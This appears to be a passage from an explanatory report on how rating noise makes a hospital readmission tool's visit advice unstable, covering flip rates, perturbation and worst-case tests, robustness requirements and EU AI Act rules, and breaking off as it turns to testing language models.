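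If a patient's average rating over many nurses would be 4 and the SEM is 1, single marks scatter around 4 with an SD of 1. The tool advises a visit if the nurse's mark is at least 0.03 SEMs above the patient's average, which happens 49% of the time. For a patient whose average is 3, the mark must be at least 1.03 SEMs above it, which happens about 15% of the time. For an average of 2, the tool advises a visit about 2% of the time. If *p* is the chance that one nurse's mark leads to a visit, two nurses working separately produce opposite advice with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

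| Frailty | Chance of a visit, if this is the patient's average | Chance that two nurses produce opposite advice, if this is the patient's average | Chance that a second nurse changes the advice, if this is the first nurse's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 17% |
| 3 | 15% | 26% | 34% |
| 4 | 49% | 50% | 56% |
| 5 | 83% | 28% | 23% |
| 6 | 98% | 5% | 10% |
| 7 | over 99% | under 1% | 3% |

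Nobody knows a patient's average rating, so the last column is calculated from the single mark in the hospital's file, assuming that marks for these patients are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and an SD of 2. The expected second mark is then 5 + 0.75 × (first mark − 5), where 0.75 is the ICC, and second marks vary around it with an SD of 2 × √(1 − 0.75²) = 1.32. After a first mark of 4, the expected second mark is 4.25, which is above the cut-off. A patient refused a visit after a mark of 4 is therefore more likely than not to get one if another nurse rates them. This is because more patients in this group have an average above 4 than below it, so a mark of 4 is more often too low than too high.

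To find the flip rate for the whole group, we treat the two nurses' marks as normal variables with a correlation of 0.75. The cut-off is (5 − 4.03) / 2 = 0.48 SDs below the mean, so each nurse puts 31% of patients below it. A standard function in statistical software gives 21% as the share of patients whom both nurses put below it. Each nurse therefore puts about 10% of patients below the cut-off whom the other does not, so a second rating would change the advice for about 20% of patients.

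This is hard to predict from an ICC of 0.75, because the ICC does not depend on where the cut-off lies. Here the cut-off is near the middle of the group's ratings, where there are the most patients. The same noise affects patients with other numbers of admissions differently, because their cut-off falls at a different rating. If frailty ratings had the same distribution in every group, the flip rates would be as follows.

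| Admissions last year | Rating at the cut-off | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 17% |
| 1 | 5.28 | 23% |
| 2 | 4.03 | 20% |
| 3 | 2.78 | 12% |
| 4 | 1.53 | 5% |
| 6 | none | 0% |

Patients with many admissions are probably frailer than the rest, so the true figures for the lower rows are likely even smaller. A single flip rate for the whole hospital would depend heavily on how many patients of each kind it discharges.

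Uncertainty in the ICC also makes the flip rate uncertain. If the ICC is between 0.57 and 0.87, the range in the French intensive-care study, the flip rate for patients with two admissions could be anywhere from 15% to 27%.

### Why noise weakens a coefficient

So far the formula has been taken as given, but noise also affects the weights that a model learns. Suppose the developers fitted the formula to single ratings with a reliability of 0.75. Among patients marked 8, some are really that frail and others received a mark that was too high. Their average over many nurses would be only 5 + 0.75 × 3 = 7.25. Their readmission rate reflects that lower frailty, so the fitted line is flatter than it would be with perfect ratings. Statisticians call this attenuation. To a linear approximation,

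fitted coefficient = reliability × coefficient for the average rating

The coefficient of 0.40 therefore implies a coefficient of 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53 for the average of many nurses.

The right weight for the hospital is 0.40, because the hospital will enter one nurse's mark and this weight already allows for marks of 8 being too high on average. As long as the noise stays the same, predictions made with it can be well calibrated, which means that among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% are readmitted. A researcher who wants to know how strongly frailty affects readmission needs 0.53, which describes that effect more accurately.

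If the noise changes, this allowance is the wrong size. Suppose the hospital's nurses work under more pressure than the developers' raters, and reliability falls from 0.75 to 0.60 because the noise variance doubles from 1 to 2. Patients marked 8 now have an average of only 6.8. The right coefficient is 0.60 × 0.53 = 0.32, and the whole formula should be roughly

log-odds of readmission = −3.6 + 0.32*F* + 0.5*A*

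The new intercept keeps the prediction for a patient of average frailty unchanged. The calculation assumes that errors in frailty ratings are unrelated to the outcome and that frailty is unrelated to admissions. If frailty and admissions are related, some of the weight frailty loses will shift to the admissions count.

If the hospital keeps the old formula, its predictions will be too extreme. For a patient with two admissions and a mark of 8, the tool reports a risk of 55% when the right figure is 49%. For a mark of 2, it reports 10% instead of 12%. Refitting the formula corrects these errors but makes the output only slightly more stable. With the noisier ratings, it lowers the flip rate for patients with two admissions from 27% to 25%, because the nurses still disagree as much as before.

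Better ratings cause the opposite problem. If the hospital starts averaging two nurses' marks, reliability rises to 0.86 and the right coefficient becomes 0.46, so the old formula gives the marks too little weight. Averaging is still worthwhile, but the hospital has to refit the formula to get the full benefit.

### When development and use measure differently

The kind of difference matters as well as its size. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, separate measurement error, which is the gap between a precise and a rough measurement in one setting, from measurement heterogeneity, where the same input is measured differently in development and in use. They describe the relation between the two measurements as

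*W* = *ψ* + *θX* + *ε*

*X* is the more precise measurement, *W* is the less precise one, *ψ* is a constant shift, *θ* stretches or compresses the scale, and *ε* is random error. A replacement blood glucose monitor with a different calibration changes *ψ*. If heavier people understate their weight by more than lighter people do, *θ* is below 1. Research studies often average several blood pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while a busy clinic takes fewer readings under less standard conditions, so *ε* is larger in the clinic.

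These differences affect different measures of performance. The most common measure is the AUC, also called the AUROC or c-statistic. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted than to one who was not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For a model with a single input that is normally distributed in both groups,

AUC = Φ((mean of the readmitted − mean of the others) / √(sum of the two variances))

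where Φ is the normal distribution function. Random error increases the variances and so lowers the AUC. A shift or stretch that affects everyone equally leaves the AUC alone because it doesn't change the ranking. Suppose the hospital's nurses all mark half a point higher than the developers' raters did. The AUC among patients with two admissions stays the same, but the share who are advised a visit rises from 69% to 77%, although the patients are no frailer.

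The error can also depend on the outcome. Luijken and colleagues point out that doctors who know which inputs a model uses may measure those inputs more carefully in patients they are worried about. This differential error can raise or lower the AUC, and a study that compares two nurses' measurements without following up the patients would not detect it.

Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) used a simulation to measure the size of these effects in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*. They generated datasets of a million people with one input, fitted a model that predicts whether an event happens by a given time, and confirmed that it worked when the input was measured in the same way. They then changed the measurement in 27 ways, repeating each for two types of model and three patterns of follow-up. The ratio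 of observed to expected outcomes was 1.00 when the measurements matched and ranged from 0.89 to 1.19 when they didn't. The AUC was 0.74 with matching measurements and ranged from 0.58 to 0.74 with mismatched ones. In the worst scenarios, the predictions were less accurate than giving everyone the average risk.

Random error caused most of the loss in AUC, while shifts mainly affected calibration. When several kinds of difference occurred together, their effects sometimes added up and sometimes cancelled. The ranges depend on how large a mismatch the study allowed. The largest random error had twice the variance of the input itself, which corresponds to a reliability of one third.

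The study also proposes an analysis that a hospital can carry out before using a model:

1. State what the model should predict, for whom, and from which measurements.
2. Compare how the validation study measured each input with how the hospital will measure it.
3. Pick one input that the hospital will measure differently.
4. Write down a model of the difference, such as the equation above.
5. Find plausible values for *ψ*, *θ* and the random error in published studies.
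6. Simulate inputs with those differences and recalculate the model's performance.
7. Report the results.

Luijken and colleagues applied these steps to a model that predicts type 2 diabetes within six years. They had records of 15,464 people and assumed that staff had measured each person's height and weight to calculate body mass index (BMI). They asked what would happen if people reported their own height and weight instead. Using figures from earlier studies, they modelled the resulting error as a shift of up to −1 BMI point, a scaling factor between 0.9 and 1, and random error with an SD of up to 1.5. The AUC hardly changed, but calibration got worse, and in extreme cases the predicted risks were about 1.5 times the observed ones. Since the average risk was only about 1%, they judged this unlikely to change clinical decisions.

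The direction of this result is surprising, because people who report their own weight tend to give figures that are too low, which should reduce their predicted risk. The way the software handles averages may partly explain this. Many functions in R, the statistical program used for the study, measure each person against the average of the new data, which removes any shift that everyone shares. According to the study, clinics are unlikely to do this, and it makes a mismatch look less harmful. A hospital should therefore run its simulation with the exact formula that its software will use.

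The seven steps cover only one input at a time and do not account for errors that are correlated across inputs. Published values for step 5 may not exist, in which case the study suggests measuring the difference directly. The hospital's double-rating study measures the noise in its own ratings, but the hospital still needs to know how reliable the ratings were that the developers used to fit the model. It should ask for that figure before buying.

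### A perturbation test for a trained model

Few models are as simple as the hospital's formula. Nobody can calculate a flip rate by hand for a model with dozens of inputs and thousands of decision trees, but anyone who can run the model can estimate one with a perturbation test. The test changes the inputs in a controlled way and records how the output changes.

Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, describe such a test for models used in banking. They take each record, add small random changes to it *K* times, run the model on every altered copy, and compare the new predictions with the original one. For record *i* the summary is

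√(sum of squared changes in the prediction / *K*)

and the average over all records gives one figure for the model. They set the noise as a share of each input's SD, round whole-number inputs back to whole numbers, and return out-of-range values to the nearest value in the data. In their main example they used 100 copies of each record, with noise of 5% of an SD for numerical inputs.

They aimed to compare models and find unstable regions, and any small amount of noise is enough for that. To estimate how often advice will change in practice, we need noise that matches real errors. The hospital's SEM is 1 point and its SD is 2, so its noise is 50% of an SD, not 5%. If the hospital tested with 5% noise, the advice would flip for only about 1.4% of patients with two admissions, and the hospital would conclude that it had no problem.

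Even noise of the right size gives the wrong answer if the hospital simply adds it to the ratings on file, because those ratings already contain one nurse's error. Adding an error with an SD of 1 flips the advice for about 13% of patients with two admissions, not the 20% that would flip if a second nurse rated them. It also makes the data noisier than anything the tool will meet in use, so the test would show poor calibration that patients would never experience. The simulation should replace the first nurse's mark with a plausible second mark. The hospital could proceed like this:

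1. Take a sample of past patients whose outcomes it knows.
2. For each patient, find pairs in the double-rating study whose first mark was similar, pick one at random, and use its second mark.
3. Where the form has categories, draw the new category from those that second raters chose in the study when the first rater chose this one.
4. Add typing errors at the rate found in the study.
5. Run the model on the new record, and repeat the whole process several hundred times.

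Drawing from real pairs reproduces occasional large disagreements, noise that grows towards one end of the scale, and other features that a normal distribution would miss. It needs a fairly large study, because with only a handful of pairs near each rating the same few differences will recur. If the study is too small, the expected second mark and its SD, calculated as in the first table, are a reasonable substitute. More runs of the model reduce the chance variation in the simulation, but they cannot correct for a small double-rating study.

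For categorical inputs, Prakash R and colleagues treat two categories as close if people in them have similar average outcomes. This measure is workable when nothing better is available, but raters do not necessarily confuse categories with similar outcomes. For example, patients who live alone might have the same risk of readmission as patients who live with a frail spouse, without any nurse mistaking one category for the other.

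The report on the test should give the flip rate, the change in the score, and accuracy and calibration on the re-rated data. In the hospital's case, a second rating changes the predicted risk of a patient with two admissions by about 8 percentage points on average. The report should give each result separately for patients close to the cut-off and far from it, because a flip far from the cut-off does more harm. It should also separate out groups whose ratings may be noisier, such as patients with confusion or those interviewed through an interpreter. If the double-rating study included too few patients from a group to estimate that group's noise, the test will use the noise estimated from other patients and may overstate how stable the advice is for that group.

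A perturbation test can also help show why a model is unstable. Prakash R and colleagues take the 5% of records whose predictions move most and look for inputs on which those records differ from the rest. They then change one input at a time and check whether the prediction moves steadily in one direction. A steep but steady response can be legitimate, because the input may really matter in that range. A prediction that rises, falls and rises again over a small range is more likely to reflect chance patterns in the training data. In the hospital's formula the risk always rises with frailty, so all of its flips come from a reasonable response to noisy ratings. Better ratings would therefore help, but a different model might not.

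### Correlated errors

Many perturbation tests add noise to each input separately, which assumes that the errors are independent. That is unlikely when one nurse fills in the whole form. Suppose the hospital's formula had a second nurse-rated input, difficulty in walking, with the same coefficient of 0.4 and the same SEM of 1. With independent errors, the noise in the log-odds would have an SD of √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, because a nurse who overrates one input tends to overrate the other, the SD would be √(0.4² + 0.4² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.4²) = 0.69. Assuming independence would therefore understate the SD by almost a fifth. If the two coefficients had opposite signs, the correlated errors would partly cancel, and assuming independence would overstate the noise.

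Prakash R and colleagues compared independent and correlated noise on data about credit card customers in Taiwan, which include amounts billed in successive months. The predictions of their three models moved between 4% and 15% less with independent noise than with correlated noise, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Their correlated noise copies the correlation between the values in the data, which can differ from the correlation between errors. Frailty and age are correlated in patients, for example, but a nurse who misjudges frailty doesn't usually get the date of birth wrong. A double-rating study shows the correlation between errors directly. To preserve it, the simulation should take the second marks for all inputs from the same pair, rather than using a different pair for each input.

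Errors can also be correlated across patients. In the hospital, consistent differences between nurses have an SD of 0.6 points. Among patients with two admissions, a nurse who marks 0.6 points above average sends 79% for a visit, while one who marks 0.6 points below average sends 58%. A simulation that draws a fresh error for every patient gets the overall flip rate right but misses this difference, because the errors average out over each nurse's patients. To capture the difference, which matters for planning the visiting team's workload, the simulation should draw one shift for each nurse and apply it to everyone she rates.

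### Stable accuracy and unstable advice

Most published noise tests measure the effect on accuracy. In *FlagGAM*, Zhao and Welsch (2026) tested a model that turns each input into simple flags, such as whether a patient's bilirubin is above a certain level, and adds up their weights. They trained it and several competitors on clean data about heart disease, income and bank marketing, then tested them on clean and damaged copies of the same cases. They damaged the data in two separate tests, either by deleting a random 25% or 50% of all entries or by adding noise of half a standard deviation to 25% or 50% of the numerical entries. They repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data, giving every model the same damaged records.

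| Model | Average fall in AUC, 50% of entries missing | Average fall in AUC, 50% of numerical entries noisy |
|---|---|---|
| FlagGAM | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.052 | 0.029 |
| XGBoost | 0.056 | 0.036 |
| Logistic regression | 0.093 | 0.041 |
| Random forest | 0.109 | 0.055 |

FlagGAM lost the least performance in both tests. Zhao and Welsch explain that a missing value sets off no flag and that noise has an effect only when it pushes a value across a threshold. The models that needed complete records had each gap filled with the input's usual value, so part of their loss reflects that method. FlagGAM's smaller loss did not always make it the best performer. With half the heart disease entries missing, XGBoost still had an AUC of 0.853, against 0.835 for FlagGAM, because it started from a higher level.

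The protocol is easy to copy, and noise of half an SD happens to match the hospital's SEM. However, the test measured only the AUC, and flags can be unstable for individual patients. If the hospital replaced its frailty rating with a flag for ratings of 5 or more, two nurses would disagree about the flag for 23% of patients. Most small errors would have no effect, but any that moved a rating across the threshold would change the score by the flag's whole weight.

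In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) show how accuracy declines as noise grows. At each noise level, they add random noise to the numerical inputs many times and calculate the model's average squared error each time. They then divide the 95th percentile of these results by the error on clean data. Plotting this ratio against the size of the noise, from zero to one SD, gives a robustness curve. A typical curve is nearly flat at first, then rises steeply, and levels off when the inputs have become almost useless.

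They suggest two ways to read off how much noise a model can tolerate: the "knee", where the curve starts to bend upwards, and the point where the error doubles. With noise in every numerical entry, the knee for a network that diagnoses heart disease came at 0.16 SDs, and the error had not quite doubled even at a full SD. For a network that diagnoses breast cancer, the error doubled at 0.30 SDs.

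The breast cancer network's error doubled under noise but was still much lower than the heart disease network's, because on clean data it was 0.020, compared with 0.106. The comparison is also uneven, because the test changed all 30 of the breast cancer network's inputs but left at least 19 of the heart disease network's 28 inputs, the categorical ones, untouched. A curve is most useful when a buyer compares models for the same task and reads off both the error and its ratio to the clean-data error at the measured noise level. At the hospital's noise level of half an SD, the curve that Levene and Harris fitted for heart disease gives an error about 1.5 times the original.

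A supplier who offers a flat curve or a stable AUC as proof still hasn't shown that the advice is stable. The 95% limit applies to the average error over all patients, not to the error for 95% of patients. Suppose that the hospital's frailty ratings have an SD of 2 among both the readmitted patients and the others, and that the two averages are 1.6 points apart, which is the gap that a coefficient of 0.4 implies. Among patients with the same number of admissions, the AUC is then Φ(1.6 / √8) = 0.71. If a second nurse rates everyone, her ratings have the same distribution and the AUC is again 0.71, yet the advice changes for about 20% of the patients with two admissions. When reliability falls to 0.60, the AUC falls only to 0.69, but the advice changes for 27% of those patients.

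### Random and worst-case tests

All of these tests draw errors at random to estimate their usual effect. A worst-case test checks whether any error within some limit could change the output. Suppose the hospital allows for errors of up to 2 points, or two SEMs, in either direction. About 63% of patients with two admissions have a mark close enough to the cut-off for such an error to flip the advice, while a second nurse would change the advice for 20%. The 63% figure does not measure how likely such an error is.

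Some tests draw a number of random errors and record the largest change that any of them causes, as Prakash R and colleagues do in one of their summaries. The result depends on how many errors the tester draws. The largest of 100 normal errors in one direction is typically about 2.5 SEMs, and the largest of 10,000 is nearly 4. A worst-case figure therefore needs a stated limit on the size of the errors.

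Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, present a tool called AURORA that searches for damaging input changes rather than testing random ones. It attacks a model with five methods and reports both an overall result and a worst case based on the most effective method. One of its measures is a flip rate, the share of predictions that change. Its name in the tool, "misclassification rate", is misleading because a changed prediction may be the correct one. Calculating it does not require the true outcomes, so a hospital can do it for patients discharged yesterday.

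Search methods designed for images often produce impossible records, such as a person with two marital statuses. AURORA gives less weight to results that rely on invalid or distant records. Without such a rule, a model could look fragile because of inputs that nobody would enter. But AURORA sets its limit from the typical values of the inputs, not from measured errors. Silva and colleagues also tested it on a model that detects intrusions into computer networks, where attackers do look for the worst case. Nurses do not, so the double-rating study is a better guide to which errors are plausible in their ratings. Worst-case results are more relevant to forms that applicants fill in themselves, since someone who knows which answer leads to approval will not make mistakes at random.

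Another worst-case measure is the smallest number of inputs whose change would flip a decision, which Ji and Darwiche (2026) call the decision's robustness in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*. In one of their examples, a tool classes a woman as susceptible to a disease because she is over 55, is overweight and has blood type A. Changing her weight and blood type together would reverse the result, but so would changing her age alone, so the robustness is one. They developed a way to compute this number exactly for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Across 19 datasets, the average robustness ranged from 1.0 to 1.9 inputs, and most of these forests classified more than 80% of test cases correctly.

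This finding is less alarming than it sounds, because the count allows an input to change by any amount. In the hospital, a patient with two admissions and a frailty of 9 and another with two admissions and a frailty of 5 both have a robustness of one, since a frailty mark of 4 would cancel either visit. But the first patient's mark would have to be about 5 SEMs lower to change the advice, and the second patient's only about 1. The count is more informative about typing errors and wrong boxes, which can be of any size. If a single wrong entry can reverse the advice, the method of Ji and Darwiche also identifies that entry, and a clerk can check it against the original form.

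## Deciding how much reliability to require

The hospital knows that a second nurse would change the advice for about 20% of its patients with two admissions, but it has not decided how many changes it would accept. No test result could contradict a requirement that "the system should be robust." A testable requirement specifies the noise that the system must withstand, the output that must stay the same, the tolerated flip rate, a band around the cut-off where flips don't count, and the patient groups to check separately.

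### A requirement for the hospital's tool

The hospital could write:

> Two ward nurses independently rate each patient's frailty on the day of discharge, and staff enter both ratings in the usual way. Among patients whose first rating gives a risk below 15% or above 25%, the second rating must change the advice for no more than 10% of them. The same limit applies separately to each group of patients with the same number of admissions, to patients with confusion and to patients who need an interpreter. Among patients with the same number of admissions, the AUC must be at least 0.70.

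The requirement applies to the advice because the visiting team acts on it. If nurses also read the predicted risk, the hospital should add a limit on how much that risk can change. The AUC condition rules out a tool that is stable only because it gives everyone the same advice.

The band from 15% to 25% follows from the earlier assumption that a visit's benefit rises in proportion to the risk and equals its price at 20%. Wrong advice for a patient inside the band costs at most a quarter of the price of a visit. A second nurse would change the advice for 41% of the patients in the band who have had two admissions, and no realistic improvement would make that figure small. A supplier could make almost any tool pass by widening the band, so the test report should state how many patients are in it. Here it contains 27% of all patients with two admissions.

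The method that gave the overall flip rates also gives the rates outside the band.

| Admissions last year | Flip rate, all patients | Flip rate outside the band | Within the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 10% | Borderline |
| 1 | 23% | 15% | No |
| 2 | 20% | 13% | No |
| 3 | 12% | 7% | Yes |

The tool therefore fails. If the hospital averaged two nurses' marks and refitted the formula, the rates outside the band would fall to about 9% for patients with one admission and 8% for those with two, and the tool would pass for both groups. The hospital can't yet judge the tool for patients with confusion or those who need an interpreter, because it has no separate noise figures for them.

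The requirement should also specify how certain the result must be. Suppose the hospital tests the tool directly on 200 patients outside the band and the advice changes for 25 of them, or 12.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 18%, so the supplier can still claim that the true rate is below the 10% limit. Requiring the whole interval to lie below 10% puts the burden of proof on the supplier, but the tool then passes only if the advice changes for at most 11 of the 200 patients. A tool with a true rate of 7.5% would need a study of about 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of passing, and few hospitals can run one that large for every subgroup. A workable compromise is to apply the strict rule to all patients together and investigate any subgroup whose observed rate is above the limit.

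### What the tolerated rate can rest on

These calculations don't show that 10% is the right limit. The hospital could justify a limit by considering how consistent nurses are without the tool, the consequences of wrong advice, whether anyone can correct it later, and what the best available ratings would allow.

The hospital could compare the tool with nurses' unaided judgment by asking both nurses in its double-rating study, before they see a score, whether they would send someone to visit the patient. If they disagreed about 30% of patients, a tool with a flip rate of 20% would make care more consistent than it is now. The hospital should not assume that an automated tool will be more consistent, because this one depends on nurses' ratings, and their disagreements carry over into its decisions.

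Judging a tool against the consistency of professionals sets too low a standard where their practice is poor. The Illinois caseworkers agreed poorly on how far to intervene, so they would set a very lenient standard for a child-welfare tool. Some disagreement between professionals also reflects facts that the tool never receives, such as a daughter who has just moved in to help. The comparison works best as an upper limit on a tool's inconsistency, since a tool that is less consistent than the staff it advises needs some other strong advantage.

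The cost of wrong advice reflects how much each flip matters. Suppose the average of many nurses' ratings, with its coefficient of 0.53, is correct. Under the earlier assumption about the benefit of visits, the noise in single ratings then costs about 3.5% of the price of a visit per patient with two admissions. For every 100 such patients, the hospital loses about the value of three and a half visits, although another nurse's rating would change the advice for 20 of them. Averaging two nurses' ratings would recover about 1.5% of the price of a visit per patient. Rating every patient twice would pay for itself only if the second rating cost less than that, which is unlikely if it takes a nurse ten minutes.

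On cost alone, the hospital should probably accept the present flip rate, or at least not pay for a second rating of every patient. This assumes the cut-off reflects the real value of a visit. If the hospital chose 20% because its team can make only a certain number of visits, the cut-off can't be used to estimate the harm of missing one. The calculation also leaves out the unfairness of refusing one patient a visit when an equally frail neighbour gets one. A hospital that considers this unfairness serious has a reason to pay for more stability than the calculation supports.

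Mistakes that someone can correct are easier to tolerate. If a tool fails to recommend a home visit after discharge, a general practitioner can still order one a week later, whereas a court can't give back the months a defendant spent in detention before trial. But someone has to notice the mistake before it can be corrected. If the tool recommends an unnecessary visit, the nurse finds the patient well and crosses her off the list. However, a patient who needed a visit but didn't get one may go unnoticed until she is back in hospital.

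Advice to refuse is also less stable in this example. Among patients with two admissions, a second nurse would change the advice for 21% of those with a recorded risk below 15%, compared with 10% of those above 25%. This is because low marks in this group are more often too low than too high. The hospital could set a stricter limit for refusals, or phone refused patients to find more of the mistakes.

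Finally, the hospital can consider how much reliability the best available inputs allow. With the average of two nurses' marks, the flip rate for all patients with two admissions would still be just over 15%. Requiring 5% for that whole group would exclude every tool that uses this rating in this way, so it wouldn't help the hospital choose between them. But if even the best ratings lead to unstable advice about something as serious as detention, perhaps nobody should use a cut-off on those ratings at all.

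This last reason is the main justification for the hospital's 10% limit, because two ratings per patient would meet the limit. Whether to pay for them depends on how much the hospital cares about treating similar patients alike, which is for its management to decide and explain.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes robustness a legal duty for high-risk systems. The main provision, given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", in particular those that arise from interaction with people. Nurses' differing ratings of the same patient fit that description well. The article lists technical redundancy, such as backups and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. Such measures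 suit a server failure better than a disagreement between raters, although a second nurse's rating is also a kind of redundancy.

Neither phrase comes with a number. "As resilient as possible" makes sense only together with the duty to be accurate, because a tool that recommends a visit for everyone is perfectly resilient. The article doesn't set out how to measure accuracy and robustness, but the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for doing so. Suppliers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, and Article 13 of the Act requires them to state there the level of robustness that users can expect. A buyer can ask for that statement and check whether it refers to average performance or to the stability of the advice.

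Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use high-risk systems. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This requirement clearly rules out using the hospital's tool on children, for example. It may not limit noise, because nurses' inconsistent ratings of the right patients could still count as relevant and representative.

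*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) is an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. It did not change the wording of Articles 15 and 26, but it postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, law enforcement, justice and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
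| Products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, still gives both dates. The later date would apply to the hospital's tool if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and the earlier one if its use falls under Annex III, for example because a public authority uses it to decide who is eligible for a service. According to a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so leaving the decision to a nurse doesn't take the tool out of the high-risk class.

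Two exceptions affect buyers. First, the amendment exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date, including new copies of the same model, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private hospital could buy an old model in 2029 that Article 15 doesn't cover. Second, for Annex I products, the Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15, where product law already gives equivalent protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. A hospital that wants a particular level of stability should put it in the contract rather than rely on the Act.

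### Standards and official guidance

A harmonised standard could supply the missing number. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference of such a standard, the Act presumes that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding requirements. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, but according to European Parliament Research they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up the work.

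The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, came a year later. The Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering news site Ingenieros.es. The standard covers quality management, which concerns how a supplier organises its work rather than how stable the output must be. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 more AI standards in development.

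The standard on robustness is at an early stage. In 2025, *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, described a single document on accuracy and robustness. A newer DIN entry gives robustness a separate part, with a start date of 4 August 2026. It matters who writes the standard, because a limit that suits suppliers may not suit patients. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request in November 2026 for more openness about how the standards bodies develop these standards.

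The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, a catalogue entry for the planned European version of Part 2, lists its subject as how to select, apply and manage formal methods. A formal method proves that no input within a stated range can change the output, whereas a perturbation test only tries a sample of inputs. The proof is easy for the hospital's formula. Risk always rises with frailty, so a patient with two admissions and a mark above 5.03 gets a visit after any error of up to one point. The user still has to choose the range, as with any worst-case test.

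In the United States, NIST's AI risk framework is voluntary and leaves organisations to set their own tolerance for risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. One condition for exclusion is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA explains how it applies the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. In the 2022 version, it advised developers to tell users about missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. Reviewing the basis for a recommendation would help a nurse notice a typing error, but not a plausible rating that is a point too low. The guidance covers which software counts as a device and sets no limit on how often advice may change.

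None of these laws, standards and guidance documents gives a tolerated flip rate, so someone has to choose every figure in the hospital's requirement. The supplier can't do this alone because the flip rate depends on the hospital's nurses, patients and cut-off. The hospital can't change the weights in the formula. The supplier could therefore state the flip rate for several levels of rating noise, such as SEMs of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points, and the hospital could measure its own SEM and keep it below an agreed value. Both should record their reasons for the flip-rate limit before they see the test results, or they will be tempted to choose one that the tool happens to meet.

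### A tool for assessing several qualities together

*Answering the Call to Go Beyond Accuracy*, by Natali, Campagner and Cabitza, describes a free online tool from the University of Milano-Bicocca for judging medical decision support. Its six modules cover robustness, the similarity of datasets, calibration, utility, the reliability of the data, and the system's effect on human decisions. Each module works separately, so a hospital can use those it has data for.

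The robustness module compares a system's performance across datasets. If the hospital has data from elsewhere, the module plots performance on those data against their similarity to the training data. A robust system's performance drops little as similarity falls. Without outside data, the module divides the original dataset in different ways to find the worst result. To measure similarity, the tool tests whether two datasets could have come from the same population and reports a p-value. With enough patients, even a trivial difference between two hospitals will produce a low p-value, so a low value does not necessarily mean that the datasets differ much.

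For calibration, the tool can check particular ranges of risk separately. This is useful near the cut-off, where a small error in the risk can change the advice. The utility module uses net benefit, which combines both kinds of wrong advice in one figure:

net benefit = share of all patients who get a visit and would otherwise be readmitted − share who get an unnecessary visit × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the cut-off. At 20%, the formula treats a missed visit as four times as bad as an unnecessary one. The module also offers a version that gives more weight to the cases raters consider most relevant.

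Among the hospital's patients with two admissions, 25% would get a visit they need and 43.5% an unnecessary one, so the net benefit is 0.25 − 0.435 × 0.25 = 0.141. Visiting everybody would give 0.116, so the tool is useful. But if a second nurse rated all these patients, the advice would change for 20% of them, while the AUC, net benefit and calibration would stay the same. A system could therefore do well on robustness, calibration and utility in this assessment while giving unstable advice to individual patients.

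The data reliability module is more relevant because it measures agreement between raters, taking into account their confidence and competence. However, it measures agreement on the outcomes used to train and test a system, such as a diagnosis. The hospital's outcome, readmission, comes from its records and leaves little room for disagreement. Most of the noise is in the frailty rating. Natali and colleagues treat agreement values below 0.67 as unreliable for most purposes and advise caution in sensitive applications for values up to 0.8. The hospital could apply these thresholds to the frailty rating's ICC of 0.75 as a rough guide, although the module uses a different statistic and an ICC alone does not show how often the system's advice changes.

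## Testing language models that give advice

The hospital's formula needs two numbers, but a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, can read a nurse's discharge note directly. Suppose a supplier offers the hospital a model that reads each note and answers "visit" or "no visit". The hospital still wants to know how often irrelevant differences between notes will change the advice. A perturbation test can measure this, but it is harder to design for text than for numbers.

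### Why text is harder to perturb

The hospital can compare a one-point change in frailty with the measure's SEM of 1 point, but changes in text have no such unit. "She can climb the stairs" and "She can't climb the stairs" differ by two characters but describe very different patients. Two nurses could also describe the same patient accurately in entirely different sentences.

A rewrite may unintentionally change the meaning. A patient who writes "I think I may have a rash" gives the doctor slightly different information from one who writes "I have a rash". Exclamation marks could be a habit, or a sign that the pain is bad. If the advice changes after such a rewrite, the model may have reacted to noise or to information.

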